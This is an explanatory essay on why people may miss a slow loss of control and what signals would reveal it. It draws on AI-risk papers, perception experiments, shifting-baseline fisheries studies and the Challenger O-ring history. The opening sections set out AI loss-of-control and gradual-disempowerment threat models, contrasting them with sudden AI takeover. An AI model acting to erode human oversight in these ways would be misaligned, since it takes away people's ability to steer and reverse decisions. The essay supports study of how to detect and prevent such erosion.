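# Why people may fail to notice a slow loss of control, and how it could be detected

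## Slow loss of control and the signals that would reveal it

A group can lose control of something that matters to it through many small steps, none of which stands out. This can happen with a fishery, a public budget, a safety rule or the running of a hospital. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the problem because people are handing over more work and decisions to AI systems. But the problem is older than AI, and much of the evidence comes from ecology, psychology and the study of accidents.

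Control means being able to steer an outcome and to reverse a decision. A town controls its bus service if it can change a route and change it back when the new route turns out badly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Under this account, people must also be able to drop or replace a goal. A tourist who insists on taking a blocked road to the airport is still pursuing a goal, but loses the holiday by not switching to another route.

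A slow loss of control is a decline, through many small steps, in people's ability to steer or reverse a process that matters to them. Handing over a task is not in itself a loss of control. A delivery company that leaves the driving to its drivers still controls whether parcels arrive on time, because it sets the routes and bonuses and can change them. It would start to lose control if it could no longer tell whether the parcels arrived, or could change nothing when they did not.

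People who had partial control of a society or an economy and now have less of it have lost something, even if full control was never possible. Some writers object that nobody ever controlled these systems, so there is nothing to lose. One version of this objection holds that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that much of control consists of watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. This dispute matters less for detection, because partial control can decline whether or not full control is possible.

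### How it differs from a sudden takeover

Official definitions mostly describe the end of a slow loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts a later wording, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the code covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

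Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control, including those in the 2025 safety report and the European code. They found no agreement, particularly on whether people can regain control afterwards. They proposed ranking cases by severity (how many people a case affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They left human disempowerment out of the ranking because they considered it too uncertain.

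Detecting a slow loss of control requires a definition that treats control as a matter of degree. A definition that applies only once control can't be regained may suit emergency planners, but it doesn't help people notice the loss in time to reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also divides the subject between two categories of risk: malfunctions, which include loss of control, and systemic risks, which include the effect of AI use on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. A slow loss of control could involve either or both.

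In a sudden takeover, AI systems outmanoeuvre people within a short time, after a jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal. A slow loss of control requires neither an opponent nor a single event. People may delegate important decisions to AI because their competitors do, or because they trust the results, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as passive loss of control. People can also lose control without AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court is less able to serve its purpose, even though the judge still presides and no AI has taken over.

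A slow loss of control can still end abruptly, and it would look sudden to anyone who saw only the last week. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens a system's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the paper's main example, AI displaces human labour. According to the paper, early prevention is hard in this case because the process starts with capable AI systems, which people largely want.

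### What a working signal needs

A thermostat controls temperature through a feedback loop, in which the result of each action informs the next. Suppose office staff want the temperature to stay within 2 °C of 20 °C. A sensor measures the air, the thermostat compares the reading with the setting, and the heating switches on or off. The next reading then includes the effect of the heating. Chin and colleagues call the parts of this loop sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop fails if the sensor takes only one reading a year, or if the heater is too weak for a blizzard, however good the readings are.

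In human affairs the corresponding thing is a feedback signal: information about the state of a process that reaches someone able to correct it, in time to do so. A working signal needs four things:

- a quantity that somebody measures; where people cannot measure the thing they care about, they use an indicator, a measured quantity that stands for it;
- a baseline, meaning the earlier state against which they compare the present;
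- a person who receives the comparison;
- the power and the time to respond.

Suppose a pipe is leaking under the floor of a rented house where the household uses 300 litres of water a day. The leak starts at zero and each week it takes one more litre a day, so after a year it takes 52 litres a day and adds about 17 per cent to normal use.

If a house with a slowly worsening leak has no water meter, nobody can measure the rise in water use, and the first sign is a soft floorboard. If there is a meter but the tenant compares each week only with the week before, the rise is a third of one per cent, which a single long shower would hide. A comparison with the same week a year earlier would show the whole 17 per cent. But nobody sees either the reading or the comparison if the landlord's bank pays the bill automatically and nobody opens it. A tenant who does open the bill still cannot fix the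 leak if the lease forbids lifting the floor and the landlord does not answer letters. And if the water company reads the meter only once a year, the joists have rotted by the time the letter comes.

The indicator can mislead even with all the parts in place. Water use, for example, also goes up when a baby arrives. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that reviews its routes using only data from its timetable app. The counts may be accurate, but they leave out many elderly passengers, so the company cuts routes those passengers need. They also describe a political party that relies on a poll that was accurate when it was taken but is wrong by the time the party uses it, because a scandal has happened since.

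### Three failures that people confuse

When someone says that a change went unnoticed, the phrase can cover quite different failures.

Nobody may have noticed the change. A tenant who compares each week with the last, for example, doesn't notice the difference even though it is there.

People may have noticed the change and judged it normal. If someone turns an office thermostat down by half a degree every week, the room gets colder even though the sensor and heating work, because the target temperature keeps falling. A profession's standards can shift in a similar way. Chin and colleagues describe a research community whose goal drifts from publishing good research to publishing as much as possible. Its members can count the papers accurately, and to them the count looks like success.

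People may also have judged the change serious without anyone acting on it. The tenant whose landlord doesn't reply, for example, knows about the leak. In larger groups, everyone may know about the problem, but each person may wait for someone else to act, lack the authority to act, or stand to lose by acting first.

A system can detect something and still misjudge it, even when everything happens in seconds. In 2018 the driving system of an Uber test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues recount that the system failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or to predict her path. Because it had already detected her, a better sensor would probably not have helped much.

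Failing to register a slow change, coming to accept it, and knowing about it without acting are different problems, and they call for different evidence and remedies. An experiment in which viewers miss a gradual change in a picture bears on whether people register slow changes, but it is very weak evidence about a safety board that has all the figures and is content with them. A survey in which most people say they are worried is good evidence that they have registered something, but poor evidence that anyone will act. More measurement helps people who lack a figure, but people whose standard has moved need a fixed baseline, and people who already know need the authority or agreement to act.

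"Creeping normality", the best-known name for slow change that escapes objection, does not distinguish between two of these failures. The American scientist Jared Diamond used the term in his 2005 book *Collapse* for the way people accept a large change that arrives in small increments, though they would have objected to the same change all at once. His example was Easter Island, where he asked why the inhabitants would have cut down their last trees. Diamond suspected that the forest had vanished slowly, over decades, so that no one faced a dramatic choice. The islanders may not have seen the forest shrinking, or they may have seen it and thought a thin forest was normal. The term fits both readings, and we cannot tell which is right because the islanders left no record of what they noticed.

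### The boiling frog

Writers on gradual change often use the story of the boiling frog. In it, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that warms slowly stays until it dies. The claim about slow warming has a basis in 19th-century physiology.

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog without a brain stayed where it was, while an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, heated intact frogs much more slowly, as described in his paper *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* (on the effect of very gradual changes of temperature on the sensory nerves). One frog, though free to jump away, sat still for 95 minutes and was rigid from the heat by the end, after the temperature had risen from about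 23 to 39 °C at roughly 0.17 °C a minute.

Heinzmann admits that very many trials with intact frogs failed, because a slamming door or a falling object was enough to make the animal move. With faster heating, even a frog without its cerebral hemispheres tried to escape at 32 °C. The successful trials show that an undisturbed frog can sit still during slow heating until it dies, but Heinzmann doesn't report the number of failures, so we can't tell how often this happens.

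In 1875, Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly, by about 0.002 °C a second. In one trial it went from 20 to 38 °C in 2 hours and 16 minutes, and in another from 20.3 to 36.5 °C in 2 hours and 19 minutes. Both frogs, two-thirds under water, stayed where they were and eventually stopped breathing. In another trial, Fratscher turned up the flame partway through, warming the water by 3 °C in five minutes, and that frog became agitated and tried to escape. William Thompson Sedgwick reviewed the conflicting results in 1888 and attributed the conflict to the heating rates.

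Some modern biologists reject the boiling-frog legend altogether. They point out that frogs regulate their temperature by moving, and would not survive in the wild otherwise. In 2002 the zoologist Victor Hutchison called the legend "entirely incorrect", saying that when water warms by about 1 °C a minute, a frog grows more and more active and jumps out if it can. The physicist Christopher Baird goes further in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (2012), claiming that a frog will try to leave no matter how slowly the water warms. His claim rests on interviews and a trial by the business magazine *Fast Company*. He also says that a frog that lands in boiling water dies, whereas in the legend it jumps out.

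The claim that a frog will escape "no matter how slowly" it is heated goes further than the better-documented trials. Hutchison's heating rate is about eight times Fratscher's. In 2018, Agustín Camacho and colleagues in São Paulo warmed bullfrogs in a dry container at 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, but eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. Even the slowest of those rates was a little above Fratscher's. So a healthy frog usually gets out, but the oldest experiments may still be right about extremely slow heating.

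Whether a frog stays in slowly heated water or jumps out does not show whether a society would miss a slow loss of control or escape one. Heinzmann also ran a small test on humans, in which warming a glass of mercury from 35.8 to 37.1 °C over seven minutes caused no noticeable sensation in two fingers held in it, but that test concerns only the skin and a harmless change of 1.3 °C. People also keep records, own thermometers and can ask each other whether the room feels warm, though they can do all of this and still not act.

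### The views and the questions between them

There are three explanations for how people could fail to notice a slow loss of control, and all three can be true together. The first is that individuals forget the starting point because their memory and perception adjust as things change. The second is that organisations come to accept small departures from their own standards until the departures are routine. The third concerns AI in particular. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that, as AI displaces people, the feedback mechanisms that have encouraged human influence and welfare will begin to break down, without any machine making a coordinated bid for power.

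The opposing view is that people would notice a gradual loss of control and push back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If a society noticed and resisted, that assumption would be false.

These views differ on five questions. Can statistics reveal a trend that people miss? Do systems give any warning before they change abruptly? Can anyone measure how much control humans have over decisions, rather than just whether a human is involved? What do measurements of AI's influence show so far? Do people act when they notice a loss of control?

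## The view that people forget the starting point

To notice a slow loss of control, people have to compare the present with the past. One explanation for why they fail is that they see the present as more like the past than it is, or remember the past as more like the present than it was. Either error could cause an attentive and honest person to miss a large change, even if no one hid it.

### Changes in plain sight

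Psychologists call the failure to notice large changes in what one is looking at change blindness. For example, people often don't notice when a stranger replaces the person they were talking to. Until 2000, every published demonstration hid the change behind a brief interruption, such as a blink, a blank screen or a cut in a film. Most researchers assumed that without the interruption, viewers would notice the change.

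Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested this assumption in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, using photographs that changed smoothly over 12 seconds. In some, an object such as a chimney faded in or out, and in others an object changed colour. Viewers knew something would change and searched for it, and at the end they clicked where they thought it had happened.

Other viewers saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the second picture. A third group saw one picture replace the other instantly, to check that the changes were big enough to see. A fourth group saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change. The table shows the share of changes each group located.

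| What changed | Instant swap | 12-second fade | Blank screen in between | Guessing from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changed colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

When objects appeared or disappeared, the difference between the fade and the blank screen was not statistically reliable. When colours changed, people did worse if they could watch the whole change than if a blank screen hid it. Some of their successes were probably lucky guesses. The size of the changed area did not reliably affect whether people found the change.

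People can miss gradual changes even in faces, which they care about. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, slowly altered the expression on a face in a realistic scene. Only 15 per cent of observers saw the change within a single trial, and the detection rate was a third of what it was when a disruption accompanied the change. Observers still noticed the changes in expression more often than colour changes in other objects in the same scene.

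In later experiments, viewers who didn't know what kind of change to expect had even lower detection rates. For *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues made 20-second videos in which a large object in the middle of the picture, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds. The videos also contained one to three quick changes, so that viewers had something to report and didn't suspect a slow one. Fewer than 2 per cent of viewers detected the slow change.

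Expectation probably explains part of the difference between that figure and the 31 per cent in the older colour experiment, where viewers were looking for a colour change. In another early experiment, people noticed more of the gradual changes as the trials went on. So people can get better at noticing slow changes once they know these happen.

### Why a slow change escapes the eye

The simplest explanation is that nothing moves suddenly. A bird taking off causes a sudden visual change that draws attention to the spot, whereas a slow fade causes very little. Simons and colleagues found that people could see the fades if they were looking at the right part of the picture, so poor eyesight does not explain why people missed them.

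They also suggest, more speculatively, that viewers expected any visible change to grab their attention and so made no effort to memorise the picture. People who expected a blank screen knew they would have to remember, which may be why they did better with colours. One woman in a pilot study realised this on her own partway through, and began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes until the end, and then look for what was different.

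Other explanations concern memory. Viewers may never store the earlier state, the latest view may keep overwriting it, or they may store both states without comparing them. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) studied what people remember after missing a slow change. In the main experiment, 417 people each watched one of the 20-second videos, and then a cover briefly hid the picture. When the picture came back, the object had its first colour, its last colour or a quite different one, and people said whether the colour matched what they had seen just before the cover.

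The cover was either plain grey, which leaves the short-lived memory of an image intact, or a busy cartoon, which wipes it out. After the grey cover, people accepted the last colour more often than the first, but after the cartoon they accepted both about equally often. In a follow-up, they also accepted a colour halfway between the two, though they were less willing to accept one from the other side of the colour wheel.

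The viewers therefore seem to have had an exact memory that was easily lost and a vague one that lasted, roughly "some sort of yellow or orange". If so, comparing the two states would have helped them little, because the lasting memory was too vague to reveal the change. The idea of two separate memories is still tentative, because the difference between the two covers was statistically clear in a first, smaller experiment but not in this one.

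The newest explanation is serial dependence, the tendency to see a thing as more like what we saw a moment ago than it really is. This usually helps, because objects such as sofas seldom change colour, and when one seems to, the cause is generally a change in the light.

Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, tested this with a cartoon sofa that slowly changed hue for up to 40 seconds. Each of about 200 people saw it once, for a random length of time, and then picked its final colour from a colour wheel. Their answers moved only about two-thirds as far round the wheel as the sofa's hue had. After the full 40 seconds, their answers best matched the sofa's hue from about 13 seconds earlier.

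In a second experiment the question appeared while the sofa was still on the screen, and the bias was larger. After 40 seconds, people's answers matched how the sofa had looked about 27 seconds earlier, and 78 per cent of them said they had noticed no change. The error also grew the longer the change had gone on. This rules out the explanation that perception runs a constant few seconds behind, because the error would then have stayed the same throughout.

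But the people who noticed nothing in this experiment gave answers that hardly changed as the sofa changed colour, which could mean that they were reporting the first colour they had seen. Frey and Whitney tested this by replacing the sofa with a boat of the same hue when they asked the question. The average error fell from about 18 degrees to about 6. The theory predicts this drop because serial dependence weakens when one object replaces another, whereas people reporting the first colour should have made the same error with the boat. The error may also have fallen because people look harder at a boat that has suddenly appeared. Frey and Whitney reply that the question about the sofa should have drawn attention to the sofa in the same way, and it did not remove the error.

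Knowing that the colour would shift did not remove the bias either. When 12 people who knew this did the task repeatedly in a laboratory, their answers still leaned towards the past, though by only about 3 degrees on average. The laboratory used a different colour scale, so the sizes of the biases are hard to compare.

In serial dependence, what a viewer saw earlier distorts how the present looks, so it is not strictly a case of forgetting the starting point. In the studies of longer periods, people instead judge the present correctly but have the wrong idea of the past. Both errors make the change look smaller than it is.

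### Heat that people stop mentioning

People judge the weather against what they are used to, and researchers can measure how quickly they get used to a change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They picked out the posts that mentioned weather and, for each county and week of the year, compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that week.

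People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and the season. A cold week in a cold season drew more comment if it was colder than the same time of year had been in the 1980s. But in counties that had already had such cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer drew extra comment. The researchers inferred from the pattern across counties that people compare today's weather with the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the period two to four years back. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise and comes only from hot and humid weeks.

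Moore and colleagues checked whether people had stopped mentioning the weather because they were coping with it better, for example by buying air conditioners. They found that unusual temperatures still made people unhappy. In posts that did not mention weather, the mood was more negative during unusual cold in cold seasons and unusual heat in hot, humid ones, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of the same conditions.

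The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, though the frog supposedly doesn't feel the heat. These people did react to the temperature, but their idea of normal had shifted.

A baseline that trails the climate by a few years can hide a great deal of warming. Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline to climate projections for this century under high emissions. The warming is very large relative to 1981–2010, but relative to the moving baseline, a typical year is only slightly warmer than people would expect, and about one year in four is cooler.

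The posts show what people found worth mentioning, but someone who no longer posts about hot summers may still know that summers have become hotter. The posts also cover less than three years, so the researchers compared counties with different temperature histories instead of following the same people for a decade. The results concern average temperatures, and the researchers point out that people may get used to floods, storms and wildfires much less easily. Experiments using records of whether lakes froze suggest that the way people see the record may also affect whether they notice a change.

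### Each generation's own normal

Over longer periods, knowledge of the starting point can be lost even if no one forgets it, because the people who remember it retire or die and their replacements never saw it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this happening among experts in his field and called it shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as its baseline and measures later losses from there. When the next generation starts, the stocks are smaller, and that lower level becomes the new baseline.

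Ten years later, researchers published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. When asked what had once been plentiful and no longer was, the old fishers listed five times as many species and four times as many fishing places as the young ones did. On their best day, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as the young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common or that the waters close to shore had ever been productive.

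Older fishers have had more days to set a record and more years to see a species decline, so career length explains part of the gap. But it can hardly account for a 25-fold difference in catch, and it doesn't explain why so few young fishers had learned about the earlier abundance from living colleagues who had seen it.

*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes a similar pattern, in which older fishers reported a larger fall since 1970 than younger ones did. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73 per cent of the older fishers who worked with beach nets said that people had overfished a certain shark. The beginners also knew that the shark was scarce, but they thought it was naturally rare there.

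These surveys compare old people with young people but don't show whether the old people remember correctly. Sarah Papworth, then a PhD student at Imperial College London, and three colleagues tried to distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about conditions before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change believe things were always as they are now.

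Telling the two apart requires a place where somebody has kept an independent record. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes how Papworth's group studied perceptions of bird populations in Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. The researchers asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds in the village in 2006 and 20 years earlier. They also asked whether sparrows, starlings, blue tits and wood pigeons had become more or less common. The first two had declined and the other two had increased.

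Younger and older people were equally good at naming the common birds of 2006, but older people were better at naming those of the past. Older people were also better at saying whether numbers had gone up or down for three of the four species (all but the blue tit). This is the pattern we would expect from generational amnesia. Residents who thought that nothing had changed also showed signs of personal amnesia, since they tended to name the common birds of 2006 when asked about the past.

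The test is small, and the two correct lists differed by only one bird. Both included wood pigeons and starlings, but the blackbird had replaced the feral pigeon. So the list results depend largely on whether people remembered one bird. The questions about rising and falling numbers are probably better evidence.

The remedy depends on which kind of forgetting is involved. If the problem is generational, young people can learn about the past by asking their elders, as E. J. Milner-Gulland, one of Papworth's co-authors, suggests. If older people have adjusted their own memories, their testimony is unreliable, and only a record made at the time will do. Milner-Gulland also says that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

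### How solid the field evidence is

In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) wrote that there was little empirical evidence for the syndrome, and added some of their own. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 separate measures of how people of different ages see environmental change. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures, younger people had it in 9, and the other 13 were unclear.

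Soga and Gaston's figure of 86 per cent leaves out the unclear cases. Including them lowers the share to 71 per cent, which is still a large majority. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of the 31 measures with a clear result). Publication bias may explain part of that difference, because fisheries researchers often set out to find an effect of age and may not have published studies that found none.

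The count weights small and large surveys equally and does not account for the size or statistical significance of each difference. The studies scored an average of 2 on a quality scale from 0 to 5. About 80 per cent of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in similar trades. People who depend on fish or rain have more reason than most to keep track of them, so the findings may not apply to office workers or members of parliament.

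A more basic problem is that most of the studies had no precise record of the past environment. When an old farmer remembers more rain than a young one does, the rain may have declined, or the old farmer may be misremembering. Soga and Gaston think such false memories had little influence, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. That makes it likely that older people are right about the direction of the change, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about its size.

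All the studies also questioned people of different ages at a single time, so they can't show directly that a community's idea of normal has fallen over the years. Today's young people might have lower baselines for other reasons, perhaps because they spend less time outdoors than their grandparents did at the same age. To measure a change directly, researchers would have to ask the same questions in the same place decades apart.

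In some places people clearly did notice. *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?* reports that 93 per cent of the men and all of the women in one survey of fishers on the island of Sainte-Marie in Madagascar said that fish had become less abundant. More than half of the men could name species that had disappeared, 31 names in all, and 84 per cent of them blamed local fishing. *Telling the same story* reports that fishers' accounts in a Brazilian fishing village agreed with the landing records, and that both showed large, valuable fish giving way to cheaper ones.

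These cases rule out the strong version of the view, in which a community doesn't notice that its fish are disappearing. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which fishers know that catches are falling but don't know how far catches had already fallen before they began fishing. The weaker version still matters because people who underestimate a loss are likely to aim too low when they try to reverse it.

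### From a sofa to a society

The link between the laboratory experiments and the field studies is an analogy, although people often mention them together as if both showed the same weakness at different speeds. The laboratory changes lasted between 12 and 40 seconds, and people could see them if they looked in the right place. A forest that thins over 30 years changes too slowly for anyone to see it happening. Simons and colleagues make the same point about growing grass and hair. So the lack of sudden movement can explain why people miss a fading chimney, but it explains little about the forest, where noticing the change depends on memory and records.

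Participants also viewed the pictures alone, without the records and neighbours that members of a society can consult. None of these experiments tested whether the people who miss a slow change of colour also miss slow changes in their town or work.

There is even less evidence that people forget the starting point when they lose control. None of these studies asked people how much influence they had over anything. Researchers can count fish and birds and measure temperatures, but there is no obvious way to measure how far a town council still makes its own decisions. It seems reasonable to expect that people who started work after their office had handed most decisions to software would regard that as normal, much as the beginners in Brazil regarded the shark as rare. None of these studies tested that expectation.

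A written record of the starting point would solve most of the problem if forgetting were the only cause. Soga and Gaston recommend giving people accurate information about the past, but warn that information often has only a limited and short-lived effect.

The history of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, suggests that records can exist and still go unused. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century. When the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration objectives for the area in 2012, it relied on data from the previous ten years, and so left out two centuries of loss. Bad memory doesn't explain this well, because the older records were available.

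## The view that organisations come to accept small deviations

An organisation's staff can see a warning, record it and discuss it, and still agree, one step at a time, to treat it as normal. This can happen even though written records should make organisations harder to fool than individuals. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book about the space shuttle that broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

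### The damaged seals

Two booster rockets helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Each consisted of steel segments, and at every joint two rubber O-rings, with putty in front of them, kept the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary one. According to the Presidential Commission on the accident (1986), neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

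Thiokol's engineers had predicted that pressure would close the joint, but in a 1977 test the joint bent open. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of objection, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to them. The table shows what happened once the shuttle began flying in 1981.

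| Date of flight or test | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| May 1982 | The secondary ring might not seal once pressure had opened the joint | NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
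| February 1984 | Gas had damaged primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, and NASA accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed a primary ring and heat had reached a secondary one | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and the secondary ring had lost 0.8 mm | Marshall's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

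NASA had measurements, a written standard and people with the power to stop a launch, but it loosened the standard over time. At first, it treated any contact between gas and ring as a defect. By 1984, it accepted erosion below the calculated maximum, because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had still sealed in the laboratory.

When a ring lost almost twice as much material as the supposed maximum in 1985, the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the calculation covered only rings that had sealed, and this one never had. He and his colleagues blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air into the joint before launch. They reasoned that the putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure, so they relied on checks at a higher pressure.

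Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew that the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As technicians raised the pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88 per cent. Across all the joints, the Commission's flight-by-flight list shows heat, soot or erosion at the rings on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15.

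Some people understood the danger. In early 1985 Thiokol tested whether a squeezed O-ring would spring back fast enough to follow the metal as the joint opened. The ring stayed in contact at 38 °C and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 24 °C. At 10 °C it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice-president for engineering in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew.

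On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could cause the seals to fail. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, recounts that company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. The joints were at about −1 °C at launch, compared with 12 °C on the coldest earlier flight.

### Why the reviews let it through

In *System Effects*, a later essay that compares the accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan argues that the decisions made sense to the people who made them. A damaged flight was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that a fix had worked. Severe damage looked like a freak event. After the cold launch of January 1985, for example, Thiokol noted that the flight had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage became frequent, it seemed to show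 that the machine was behaving as predicted.

NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure money from Congress. It stopped flights over clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not over an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed able to withstand.

Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to mean that an organisation's layers can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA put each launch through four levels of review, but the upper levels depended on analysis from the lower ones. On 8 February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed account of the damage so far, including the effect of cold, but nobody mentioned cold at the top-level review on 21 February. The presenters called the damage acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had decided more than two years earlier that it could not count on the second ring.

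According to Vaughan, NASA's staff were convinced that they had followed all the rules and so had done everything possible for safety. The main decisions went through official channels. NASA required a backup, but officials could waive that requirement, and one did so less than a week before the sixth flight. Mulloy could also waive his own launch constraint.

But the Commission also found breaches of the rules, although the staff may have believed that they had followed every one. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to a higher level, and Marshall apparently did not report this one. Several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still described the joint as having a backup long after the reclassification.

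Vaughan also writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and that the question was how they judged the risk. Some testimony contradicts this. John Young, chief of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal" and said that nobody he knew had been aware of it. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that there was no dependable backup. The Presidential Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the eve of the launch.

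The Commission blamed managers more than Vaughan does. It concluded that they knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell senior officials. In both accounts, working-level staff had seen the warning signs for years, but the people who could have grounded the shuttle heard a milder description of them.

### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

Vaughan's account concerns one agency. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) offered a general reason why work drifts towards danger. *Risk management in a dynamic society* describes everyday work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes broke past the first, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that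 save money or effort, which pushes the work towards the accident boundary.

People can tell when they are close to the other two boundaries, because losses show up in the accounts and tired staff know they are tired. They have no comparable sign that they are close to an accident, and extra protection can make it harder to see how close they are.

Suppose a workshop has a metal press with a guard, and a second worker checks that the operator's hands are clear. The operator removes the guard to save time, and no one gets hurt because the second worker is still checking. Later the second worker gets busy and checks less often, assuming that the guard is in place. Each shortcut looks safe because the other worker is supposed to be maintaining a protection. Neither can see where the boundary is, because it depends on what the other does. Similarly, as long as the second O-ring held, damage to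 the first had no visible consequence.

According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of the paper, Rasmussen also held that people never follow rules to the letter. If so, investigators will find that people broke rules before almost any accident, but they would find the same on an ordinary day.

The model is plausible but hard to test. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which pressure for better performance pushed an organisation towards the limit of safe operation, as Rasmussen had predicted. Because the simulation had Rasmussen's pressures built in, it shows that the idea is coherent, but not that real organisations drift this way, or how fast.

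### An experiment that did not hold up

Laboratory evidence once seemed to show that people accept misconduct more easily when it grows by small steps. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far out.

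Every jar held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The rest saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, but those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for those who had seen the sudden jump.

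In a second experiment, 74 people went through the first 12 rounds, then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. This suggested that people had partly come to believe the inflated figures, though their estimates stayed well below $14.
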